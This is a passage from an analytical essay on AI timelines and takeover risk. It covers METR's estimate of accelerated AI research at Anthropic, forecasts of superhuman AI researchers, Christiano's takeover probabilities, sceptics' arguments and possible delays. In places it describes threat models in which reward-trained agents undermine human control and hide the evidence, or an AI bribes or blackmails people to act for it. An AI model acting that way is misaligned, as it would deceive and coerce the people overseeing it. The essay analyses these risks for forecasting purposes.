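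### What METR found at Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research, as described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

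The main published evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

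Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could easily miss the change, because a single jump with the Mythos model and an otherwise unchanged trend could explain their progress. That explanation no longer fits when the company's unreleased models are included. He also notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The result is somewhat easier to believe because it contradicts what the investigators expected.

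The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its size. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but thinks other factors helped to start it in late 2025. One obvious candidate is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of these models. An invention like that can give progress a one-time boost even if AI did none of the research behind it.

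Readers cannot check METR's guess about the cause, because the reasons for it are not public. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's investigators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Mowshowitz infers from the redactions that the full case is stronger than the public one, which may be right, but people outside the two organisations cannot check this.

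Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace of AI progress would take a very large increase in research labour. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the investigation. Progress in AI comes partly from better software and partly from more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, software has to supply all the extra speed. If software used to provide half the growth, its contribution must grow three times as fast for the total to double. If it used to provide two-thirds, its contribution must grow two and a half times as fast.

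Better software depends on both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra treats the two as equally important, so she squares the required speed-up to find how much labour must increase. A range of two to three, already widened to allow for doubt about AI's share, becomes four to nine. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, so labour has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. She roughly estimates that AI must now be multiplying the work of Anthropic's researchers by about ten, as if each of them had ten days for every calendar day.

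Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve. The match is encouraging, but people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median participant said that AI tools had made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and METR gave tentative reasons to doubt even those answers. Measures of output can also mislead. Anthropic found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but cautioned that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

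Sceptics can also use Cotra's arithmetic. If ten times the labour only doubles the pace, then scarce computing power and diminishing returns are already slowing the loop considerably. For an explosion, the multiplier has to keep rising. Cotra thinks this is the reasonable default, because each improvement in AI should speed researchers up further, and she says that a naive extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year. But a single year of faster progress, most of it measured by one index at one company, is about as consistent with a one-time, permanent increase in speed as with the start of continuing acceleration.

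Faster progress does not mean that existing systems are dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models was low as of 15 July. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" a further threshold in its safety policy, for AI that dramatically accelerates progress, and Cotra thinks it already has.

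### From a doubled pace to a date

Five days after METR published, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project released new forecasts. They inferred from METR's estimates that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. On this measure, the world was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although progress in 2025 had lagged behind it. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large speed-up by November had been under 4% even in Kokotajlo's forecast, the group's most aggressive.

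They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%, and reached their forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 by comparing several methods:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste, its judgement about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 | Leaves out any further speed-up from automation |
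| Extend the growth in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 | Staff may exaggerate, though the assumed growth may also be too slow |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI carries out | Late 2027 | Leaves out any further speed-up from automation |
| Extend the rise in speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 | The date depends on whether staff reports are accurate |
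| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | During 2027 | Assumes a software-only singularity |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only simulated futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 | The unfiltered model had considered such a speed-up very unlikely |

All six dates fall within about eighteen months of one another, but the methods behind them overlap. Most use data from Anthropic, and several depend on the same METR estimate or the same staff reports. If Anthropic's figures are unrepresentative, or its engineers are too enthusiastic, several of the dates will be wrong for the same reason.

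The earliest date also deserves the most suspicion. When something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the miss may be bad luck, or the model may be wrong in some basic way. Keeping only the few simulated futures that match the surprise doesn't fix a basic flaw. The forecasters looked for the reason their model had failed but could not reach a strong conclusion. They also found that the date moves later if the chosen futures must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, because the speed-up in those futures grows more slowly than in a typical run. They warn that they published in a hurry and may have made errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main result.

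Their methods have changed a lot in a short time. Their original model based its date for automated coding on METR's measure of how long a programming task AI can complete. In August, they wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this approach had "huge weaknesses". It was unclear what task length, if any, would amount to full automation, and people disagreed strongly about whether the trend would bend upwards. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, which requires a good measure of the speed-up.

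An important assumption in the November forecast is how fast AI's research taste improves. In *AI Takeoff*, LessWrong contributor ronbodkin (2026) worked with Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on a variant of the model that divides research taste into two skills. One is choosing small experiments whose gains will carry over to full-sized models. AI can practise this because the large run provides a check on the choice. The other is judging whether a better test score means a better AI, which is much harder to check. If both skills improve at the rate the AI Futures Project assumes, the variant predicts Top-Expert-Dominating AI in June 2027. A serious objection is that the second skill may improve more slowly. If it improves at a sixth of that rate, the predicted date moves twenty months later, to February 2029.

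Lifland and colleagues connect these dates to takeover. They argue that companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and that letting a misaligned one design its successors would put humanity in an extremely bad position.

### Christiano's estimates

Christiano forecasts takeover itself. He runs the Alignment Research Center, formerly led alignment work at OpenAI, and helped invent the method companies use to train chatbots on human feedback. In his September statement he estimated the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He added that he was expressing how big he thought the problem was, and that the figures did not come from a model.

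By November his one-year figure had more than doubled. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, asked him how likely AI was to take over or disempower humanity in the next 6 to 12 months. Christiano answered that it looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development did not slow, and the risk of takeover at well above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he pointed to METR's finding and to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month.

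The one in three applies only if nobody slows down, while the 10% includes the possibility that somebody will. Dividing the 10% by the one in three gives about 30%, but because of this difference, that isn't his estimate of how likely superintelligence would be to take over.

His scenario broadly follows the loop described above. Companies automate AI research, which he thinks could take several months to several years. Within six months of full automation, algorithms could improve more than they have in the nearly ten years since researchers invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. At some point, people would probably become unable to control what they were building. Companies train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can, and such an agent might learn to undermine human control and hide the evidence. Staff might not notice in time. If they did, they might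 be afraid to stop, because their security is too weak to prevent a rival from stealing the work and racing ahead. He thinks no single current approach to alignment has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

Press reports have also attributed a three-year figure to Christiano. *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he put the chance of takeover near 50% over three years if AI companies fail to take proactive steps. In his quoted words, the three-year period and the odds appear separately. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto that month by saying "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", without giving a number. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes what appears to be the source of the 50%. Christiano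 said that if developers built AI as quickly and in as easy a way as they could, "we would be looking at something like a coin flip". That remark depends on a strong condition and gives no time limit.

The three-year figure he put in writing is therefore the 15% from September, which does not depend on any particular assumption about how companies behave. His current estimate is probably higher. A constant 10% yearly risk would give a 27% risk over three years, but he might well expect the yearly risk to change. The 50% is not his overall forecast.

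He also told the audience that there was "maybe" a 20% chance that misaligned AI would stop them from living normally within a year. This is twice his figure for takeover because it also covers other harms, such as collateral damage. He said an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). That would make their lifetime risk of dying from AI higher than their risk of dying from cancer or heart disease.

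It is hard to say how much weight these numbers deserve. Christiano knows the technical subject as well as almost anyone, and he has given concrete reasons for changing his mind. But his estimate went from 4% to 10% in ten weeks and could move again just as quickly. His case also depends on several steps beyond the acceleration that METR measured: research must be fully automated, an explosion must follow, and AI must want power and manage to get it.

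### A sceptic whose median is 2040

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that an intelligence explosion will happen so soon. He debated the question with Kokotajlo in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Patel describes their main disagreement as the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. He puts Erdil's estimate at around 20% and Kokotajlo's above 50%. Erdil himself said 10 to 20% over the next three years.

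Erdil doubts the software-only loop. For Kokotajlo to be right, AI would have to make about ten years of progress in six months with a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed supply of real-world data. It would have to keep finding large improvements even after its efficiency had multiplied many times. Erdil doesn't rule this out, but he thinks the evidence is too thin for high confidence. METR's report doesn't obviously refute him, since a doubled pace is far short of ten years of progress in six months.

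Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, though it could take until 2028 or 2029. He expects progress to accelerate a lot afterwards, and weaknesses such as AI's need for far more data than a person to disappear fairly quickly as the automated researchers work on them. He claims that people will probably lose control in a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially, and he corrected Patel for introducing him as someone who believes AI is likely to kill everyone within a few years. He and Patel also disagreed about how well powerful AI would treat people and whether the mostly pleasant manner of current systems is good evidence about later ones, but those questions affect whether a takeover happens more than when.

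Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, responds to readers' objections in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). One reader, who uses AI at work every day, reports seeing nothing like the progress Patel describes. Patel concedes that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, and that a system that can solve a Millennium Prize problem still cannot edit his videos. But he argues that AI only has to be good at AI research, and that this narrow skill then produces AI with broader skills. He imagines as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

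A critic, Cindy Wu, replied that AI improves quickly where its performance can be scored, but that this argument overlooks how hard it is to turn a vague goal into a score the AI can't game and to supply the data and tasks that go with it. Patel answers that good scores for general ability already exist. Developers can measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. Improvements in learning methods also tend to carry over to other tasks. Researchers designed the Transformer for translation, but it also works well for generating images.

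On data, he cites an experiment he ran with Jerry Han, a Princeton student. They compared how much public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 had improved pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and found that the datasets had contributed more. Most of those gains came from better ways of filtering text and generating artificial text, which AI researchers do without any other expertise, so the result lends little support to the sceptics' argument that AI can't invent data about the world.

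That answer is convincing for pretraining, but less so for jobs whose methods nobody has written down. The writer Tom Reed, whom ronbodkin quotes, argues that in most fields outside coding, the necessary data will appear only once companies use AI throughout the economy. If Reed is right, the loop will be delayed until businesses adopt AI, which they do slowly. The delay could easily last years or a decade or two, which is about the difference between Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts.

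That difference matters little to the argument about this century. Erdil gives even odds that AI will reach full automation by 2040, which would leave sixty years of the century. He expects that by the end of 2027 AI will beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. He and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities were not hugely far apart, and that on either view society needs a plan it does not have.

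Even a loop that slows down can produce large improvements by 2100. In the illustration with *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes longer than the last, but the thousandfold improvement still arrives in the early 2050s, even with no new chips. Erdil largely rejects the intelligence explosion, yet he still gives a date of 2040 for capability, though not for takeover. For the capability date to fall after 2100, ordinary progress from more chips, more data and human researchers would have to stall as well.

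## What could delay powerful AI beyond this century?

AI became a research field in 1956, and one of its central aims has always been to build a machine that can do whatever a human mind can. Seventy years without success is some evidence that such a machine won't arrive until after 2100, even without a theory of what current systems lack. We can roughly calculate how strong that evidence is.

### What seventy years without success imply

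Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956. Each year she learns how much effort has gone into AI and that AGI still does not exist, but nothing about how the work is going. Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. Her forecast would be an outside view, based on how ambitious projects tend to go rather than on the details of AI research.

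The simplest way to make this estimate is with Laplace's rule of succession. Laplace imagined someone who knows only that the sun has risen on each of *N* days. If each sunrise has the same unknown chance, and every value of that chance is equally likely to begin with, the probability of another sunrise is (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). For AGI, each year is a trial, and every trial so far has failed. After 64 failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/66, and it shrinks slightly with each further failure. The cumulative chance is about 20% by 2036 and 55% by 2100.

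Davidson thinks these figures are too high because the rule starts from a 50% chance of success on the first trial, which would have given the field's founders even odds of finishing within a year. He replaces that 50% with a smaller chance, 1/*X*, which he bases on comparable cases, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. In a simple version of his rule, after *n* years of failure, the chance of success within the next *m* years is *m*/(*X* + *n* + *m* − 1). With *X* = 300, this gives a 4% chance by 2036 and 18% by 2100.

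Calendar years are a crude measure of effort, since far more people work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson's central estimate for 2036 rose to 8% when he counted trials in researcher-years and to 15% when he counted them in computing power. After weighing the versions together and allowing some chance that AGI is impossible, he put the probability of AGI at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, with a plausible range of 5% to 35% for 2100.

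On a careful outside view in 2021, AGI was four times as likely to arrive after 2100 or never as it was to arrive this century. Six more years without AGI only lower the estimate in the simple version from 18% to 17%. But Davidson offered his numbers as a starting point to update with evidence about AI itself, and most of that evidence has pointed to earlier dates. By 2023, even the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study gave powerful AI a 90% chance by 2100. Anyone who wants to return to 20% or lower now needs to name something that will stop progress.

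### A missing ingredient

Rodney Brooks and Yann LeCun both think that large language models (LLMs), the technology behind today's chatbots and AI agents, lack something that training on more text with more chips won't provide. Brooks is a roboticist who has worked in AI since 1976 and publicly scores his own dated predictions every January. Brooks (2026) argues in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that an LLM learns which word is likely to come next, so it produces text that sounds like an answer. It has no memory it can update beyond the text in front of it. He thinks a coherent agent would need a record of past episodes, and probably a model that keeps learning while in use.

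LeCun emphasises planning. He wants AI to have a "world model" that predicts the results of actions so that it can choose between them. That would mean training on video, audio and other noisy data as well as text. In an April lecture covered by Brown University (2026), he dismissed the industry's bet that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence as "complete BS". His company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to build world models. This gives him a commercial interest in the claim, but it also suggests that he doesn't expect them to take a century.

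Brooks makes a better argument for a very late date in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026). He estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. Researchers published the first computational model of a neuron in 1943 and settled on roughly today's version in 1960. Neural networks overtook other methods of labelling images only in 2012, and LLMs took another decade. If the missing ingredient is as far off now as LLMs were in 1960, it will arrive in the 2080s, or after 2100 if it is as far off as they were in 1943. When a reader suggested that such cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people had made the same "this time is different" mistake in all his examples.

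Some of the sceptics' evidence no longer holds. The complaint that LLMs merely produce plausible text is hard to maintain after November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with prime numbers and open since 1859. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls a dinner companion asking him the night before whether AI would need several more years to do it. Programming changed just as abruptly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) recounts how the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents in October 2025 and thought they would need another decade. Two months later, after trying some new ones,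 he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer".

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, replies that an exceptional mathematician guided the models for months, which would have been unnecessary if AGI had arrived. That describes this proof fairly, but it fits some other results less well. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), a 16-year-old running her own AI pipeline from a laptop generated solutions to some open problems in combinatorics that same month. VentureBeat agrees with Marcus that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. Choosing what to work on may therefore be a gap in AI's abilities, though a much narrower one than sceptics described in January.

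Examples from the physical world have held up better. At Davos in January, LeCun argued that LLMs succeeded because "language is easy", and pointed to the lack of domestic robots and of cars that can drive themselves anywhere (Fortune, 2026). He made a similar point after the Riemann proof, joking that an AI that still can't drive is a funny sort of superintelligence (Imperatrice, 2026, *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »*).

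Driving is becoming a weaker example. In mid-2026, Brooks agreed in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* to count Waymo's taxis as driverless for one of his predictions, although remote staff sometimes tell the cars what to do. When a power cut in San Francisco turned off the traffic lights in December 2025, so many cars requested human confirmation that they blocked junctions. Household robots are a stronger example, because Brooks, whose former company has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, knows of no reliable demonstration of a robot helping an elderly person into bed, washing them or helping them use the toilet.

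Kokotajlo, interviewed by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), claims that whenever critics have named a barrier to deep learning, researchers have overcome it within a couple of years. That is too generous, since Brooks began building humanoid robots in 1992 and good robot hands are still not generally available. But AI may not need robot hands to take over if it can persuade or pay people to do physical work for it. Of the remaining barriers, Kokotajlo takes AI's need for so much data most seriously, though he thinks it matters less in AI research.

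Brooks's own dates don't reach 2100 either. He expects no robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. His date for a robot that understands people as a six-year-old does is "not in my lifetime", by which he means not before 2050. These are the earliest dates he expects, so they are compatible with 2150 but give no particular reason to expect it. The eighty-year history of neural networks he describes also began with a handful of researchers, whereas a search for the next idea would involve vastly more people, as well as AI systems that already do some of the research.

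### Money, power and chips

Much of AI's progress has come from spending more, and spending can't keep growing at its recent pace. Brooks notes that training a new model now costs billions of dollars and requires new power generation and data centres full of the most expensive chips. If the largest training run costs $5 billion and the cost triples every year, it would exceed today's world output in about nine years. Investors could lose patience long before that. AI shares were already in trouble in November, and Marcus asked why even the Riemann proof was not rescuing the market.

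A slowdown in spending during the 2030s is therefore likely if AI hasn't transformed the economy by then. Cotra's projection for the largest training runs amounts to about 36% more computing power each year until 2100, but even 10% annual growth would multiply their computing power almost 1,300-fold over 75 years. Powerful AI would be delayed beyond this century only if shortages lasted for generations and nobody found cheaper methods, even though such methods would be worth a fortune. Brooks himself expects high costs to drive researchers to look for replacements for current methods. He also points out that a few stubborn researchers kept working on neural networks even though others dismissed them many times.

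### Falling birth rates

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the world may run out of innovators before it develops powerful AI. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* he assumes that the rate of innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the world economy. Birth rates are falling almost everywhere, so he expects the population to peak in about thirty years and then shrink. The economy would shrink with it, and innovation would slow to a stop, perhaps for centuries.

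A shrinking economy still produces something, and Hanson calculates how much. If the economy has been doubling every *D* years and then halves every *H* years, everything it produces during the endless decline equals what continued growth would have produced in *D* × log₂(1 + *H*/*D*) years. He takes *D* as about 24 and adds the thirty years before the peak:

| Children per woman | Economy halves every | Innovation left, in years at the old pace of growth |
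|---|---|---|
| 1.68 | 120 years | 92 |
| 1.48 | 60 years | 73 |
| 1.05 | 30 years | 58 |

In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, Hanson describes his default vision of the future as a decline lasting several centuries, with the population eventually recovering through insular, high-fertility groups such as the Amish. He sees only an "off chance" of human-level AI before then.

The assumption about innovation is debatable. A reader of Hanson's blog objected that innovation also drives population growth, and that better institutions could get more ideas out of fewer people. Even if Hanson is right, much of the decline comes too late to affect whether AI arrives this century. In his middle case, the world would still get about 54 years' worth of innovation by 2100, instead of roughly 75. That loss would matter a great deal if AI would otherwise arrive in 2090, but very little if Erdil's median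 of 2040 is about right, because the population would not yet have peaked.

Hanson accepts that cheap human-level AI would remove the problem, because machines would replace the missing workers. His argument therefore depends on AI already being far away. The economist Scott Sumner, in *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, sees three possible futures: AI progress slows dramatically "for some hard to specify reason", billions of robots do almost every job, or superintelligence creates a world he can't imagine. A long pause in innovation is consistent only with the slowdown, and falling birth rates are unlikely to cause that slowdown in the next twenty years.

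### A deliberate halt

Governments could forbid the development of powerful AI. The most detailed recent proposal for slowing it is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), a year-by-year scenario of what the group thinks should happen. Under its strategy, called Plan A, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it until the world is ready.

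Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* how two governments that don't trust each other could make such a deal work. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors can control where new chips go. They can find nearly all the existing chips from sales records and the high power use of large data centres. The governments then move the chips to licensed sites, where each side can monitor what the other is training. They raise the permitted level of AI capability together, stop in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts, and put huge numbers of these AIs to work on alignment.

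Kokotajlo wants the two sides to destroy the newer data centres if the agreement fails. Computing power would keep growing during the deal, so a race that restarted afterwards could otherwise have ten or even a hundred times as much as before. He and his co-authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

The planners themselves think a ten-year delay is unlikely, and a delay past 2100 would have to last more than seventy years. *Executive summary*, by hardlyworking1, reports that they considered a complete and permanent pause, called Plan S, and expect it would almost certainly fall apart within years or decades. Alexander gives several reasons to keep a pause short. Nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades before expiring in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The project estimates that a country could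 hide about 1.5% of its chips, which might be enough to produce an intelligence explosion in somewhat more than a decade. Cheaper computing, which Dung also stressed, could eventually let a university train an AI that once required a city-sized data centre. And the longer the world waits for AI's help, the longer it is exposed to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics.

For a treaty halting the development of powerful AI to have a 50% chance of lasting until 2100, its risk of collapse must stay below 1% a year. One failure in about three decades of arms control suggests a risk nearer 3%, although a single case is weak evidence. At 3% a year, the treaty would have about a one in ten chance of lasting until 2100.

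A lasting halt would also need different rules from Plan A's. Plan A makes AI research public so each side can check on the other, but over seventy years a growing stock of public algorithms would help anyone who wanted to cheat. Governments would probably have to restrict the research itself and stop chips from improving, which would affect every industry that uses computers. Each new generation of leaders would have to accept these restrictions to prevent a danger they had never seen. A frightening accident could create the political will for a halt, but the memory of the accident would fade.

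Plan A allows an indefinite pause if nobody solves alignment. Alexander imagines AIs advising people to wait until 2100 for superintelligence, and thinks people should then follow that advice. But by the time they gave it, trustworthy AIs would have the final say over nuclear weapons and could stop humans from breaking the deal. The version of the pause most likely to last a century therefore depends on very capable AI already existing. It would delay superintelligence, but AI able to take over might be running in guarded data centres from the mid-2030s.

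### War, disaster and combined delays

A war over Taiwan could destroy factories that make many of the world's best AI chips, and a nuclear war could do far more damage. Either would set AI back, but a delay lasting until 2100 seems much less likely. Intel in the United States and SMIC in China also make AI chips, and many copies of the published research would survive. A disaster that destroyed the factories, the knowledge and the ability to rebuild would itself be close to an existential catastrophe.

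War can also speed technology up. Brooks observes that outside events usually delay new technologies, but sufficiently bad ones sometimes speed them up. Germany developed the V-2 rocket in the early 1940s and launched more than 3,000 armed ones in the last eight months of the war in Europe. Governments that believed AI would decide a conflict might well spend heavily on it and drop any safety rules they had.

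A war can prevent powerful AI only if it happens before that AI exists, so the later powerful AI would otherwise arrive, the more likely a war is to prevent it. If the risk of a sufficiently destructive war were 1% a year, which is only an illustration, the chance of one would be 13% by 2040 and 52% by 2100.

Several delays together make a better case for a date after 2100 than any one alone. Suppose the missing ingredient needs sixty years of research at the old pace, about as long as Brooks counts from the standard artificial neuron to LLMs. In Hanson's middle case, only 54 years' worth of that research gets done by 2100, so the ingredient would arrive next century even without a treaty or a war. An investment crash or a ten-year halt would make this more likely. The forecast is coherent, but it requires AI to contribute almost nothing to research for the rest of the century, and METR's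 investigators already attribute most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI.

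## Could takeover come long after AI surpasses people?

The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration expected powerful AI this century but didn't expect it to displace humans until around 2450. They didn't rely on slumps, shrinking populations or treaties, which would delay powerful AI itself. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the gap between the two dates among its unanswered questions and offers only a preliminary explanation, based on written rationales and three follow-up calls.

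Part of the explanation is that powerful AI, as the study defined it, could still be worse than people in one domain out of twenty. Rosenberg and colleagues found that sceptics expected a "long tail" of important tasks to still need humans, as happened with self-driving cars. The sceptics also cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that grasping and walking are harder to automate than chess. Two of them doubted that AI could learn much more from text, and said they would change their view of AI progress if it could train on sensory data as people do. The median sceptic also gave a 20.4% chance that somebody would develop powerful AI by 2100 but nobody would deploy it widely, because of its cost or a collective decision. The concerned group's median was 4%.

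The sceptics' long-run expectations varied a good deal. Some thought AI would remain a tool, like the internet. Others expected AI agents that people or other AIs kept in check, a gradual merger of humans and machines, or a collapse of civilisation followed by recovery. One sceptic wrote that a vastly superintelligent AI would "of course" take power, and that they would mostly be upset if it didn't, because its training would have given it human values. The 2450 median therefore combines forecasts from people who expect to lose control late and people who expect a welcome handover.

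A sceptic with the pseudonym James said that superintelligence would take longer to build than people think, that it would then take time to become misaligned, and that killing everybody would take a long time after that. Some of this delay comes before the capability date and some after it. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* calls a delay like the first of these the "Bostromian superintelligence gap", after the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It runs from AGI to an AI that could achieve a century of technological progress in a year if it had its own laboratories and factories. The essay suggests that limits on training data make it easier to improve AI within the human range than beyond it.

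Once AI surpasses people, the wait for a takeover depends on the chance of one each year. If that chance were 10%, the median wait would be under seven years. At 1%, it would be 69 years. For the median wait to be 350 years, the time from 2100 to 2450, the chance would have to be about 0.2% a year. Anyone who expects a gap of centuries has to explain either why AI would remain unable to take over or how people would keep the chance that low for so long.

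### Factories and supply chains

In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026), the physicist and science-fiction writer Shahin Kaveh accepts that machines could surpass the best humans, but doubts that they could quickly kill everyone. Kaveh complains that extinction scenarios contain tens of thousands of words on how an AI becomes misaligned, but only two or three vague paragraphs on how it kills everyone. Kaveh thinks the physical world is unlike chess, where you can be sure that a much stronger player will beat you even if you don't know how. It would take a long time, Kaveh argues, to move enough material across the globe to build a machine civilisation, and an AI would also have to prepare a coordinated attack in many countries without anyone noticing.

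Kaveh mainly objects to the ending of *AI 2027* in which an AI kills humanity in 2030 because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels. The objection to that date is reasonable, but it is much weaker against takeover than against extinction. An AI that needed people to run mines, ships and chip factories would have a reason to keep them alive and working. Rulers have always depended on the people they ruled, and an AI could likewise take control decades before it stopped needing human labour.

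The supply chains might also grow faster than Kaveh expects. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), estimates how fast an economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work. He uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. For example, aluminium smelters buy electricity and ore, and aircraft manufacturers buy aluminium. In today's economy, extra factories are of little use without extra workers, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. If factories could also make the workers, most output could go into more factories and robots. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest possible growth of an economy that produces all its own inputs.

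Using 2017 US data on 402 industries, Binder finds that physical output could double about once a year. Allowing for construction delays, it would still double in well under two years. He assumes no new technology and no superintelligence. A $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of one worker earning $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, finds a similar growth rate and describes an earlier stage, before robots are plentiful, in which AI directs human workers.

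The early years would be slower, because there are few robots and few machine tools for making them. In Binder's model of the transition, total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years, then again in another two. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

Most economists expect far less, tending to predict a few percentage points at best, comparable to the effect of earlier general-purpose technologies, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the longer series behind Binder's article. The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that his analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence about how likely it is. That objection seems right, since his yearly doubling is a ceiling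 for an economy that reinvests nearly everything, and it requires AI that can do any human job and operate machinery. Binder thinks current systems are not close to that.

Still, slow construction doesn't easily explain a gap of centuries. Even if the economy kept doubling only every 24 years, as Hanson assumes it has until now, it would double fourteen times between 2100 and 2450 and become more than 16,000 times larger. Slow construction could explain the delay only if Hanson's long economic decline occurred or if there were some barrier that this much growth would not overcome.

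An AI might not need new factories. If it controlled the money and software that companies and ministries depend on, it could use existing factories and their staff. One concerned participant in the 2023 study suggested that an AI could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it, or do everything it needed through computer systems. A government might also misuse an AI and then lose control of it.

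Neither advances in robotics nor economic growth figures are likely to settle the disagreement soon. One sceptic thought it 75% likely that an AI-controlled robot could assemble a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions by 2030, but would have kept a 1.1% estimate of existential catastrophe even if that happened. If world economic growth exceeded 15% in any year before 2070, ten of the 22 participants would raise their estimates of existential catastrophe, eight would lower them and four would leave them unchanged. Some reasoned that such growth would show that people could control very capable AI.

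### Slow adoption

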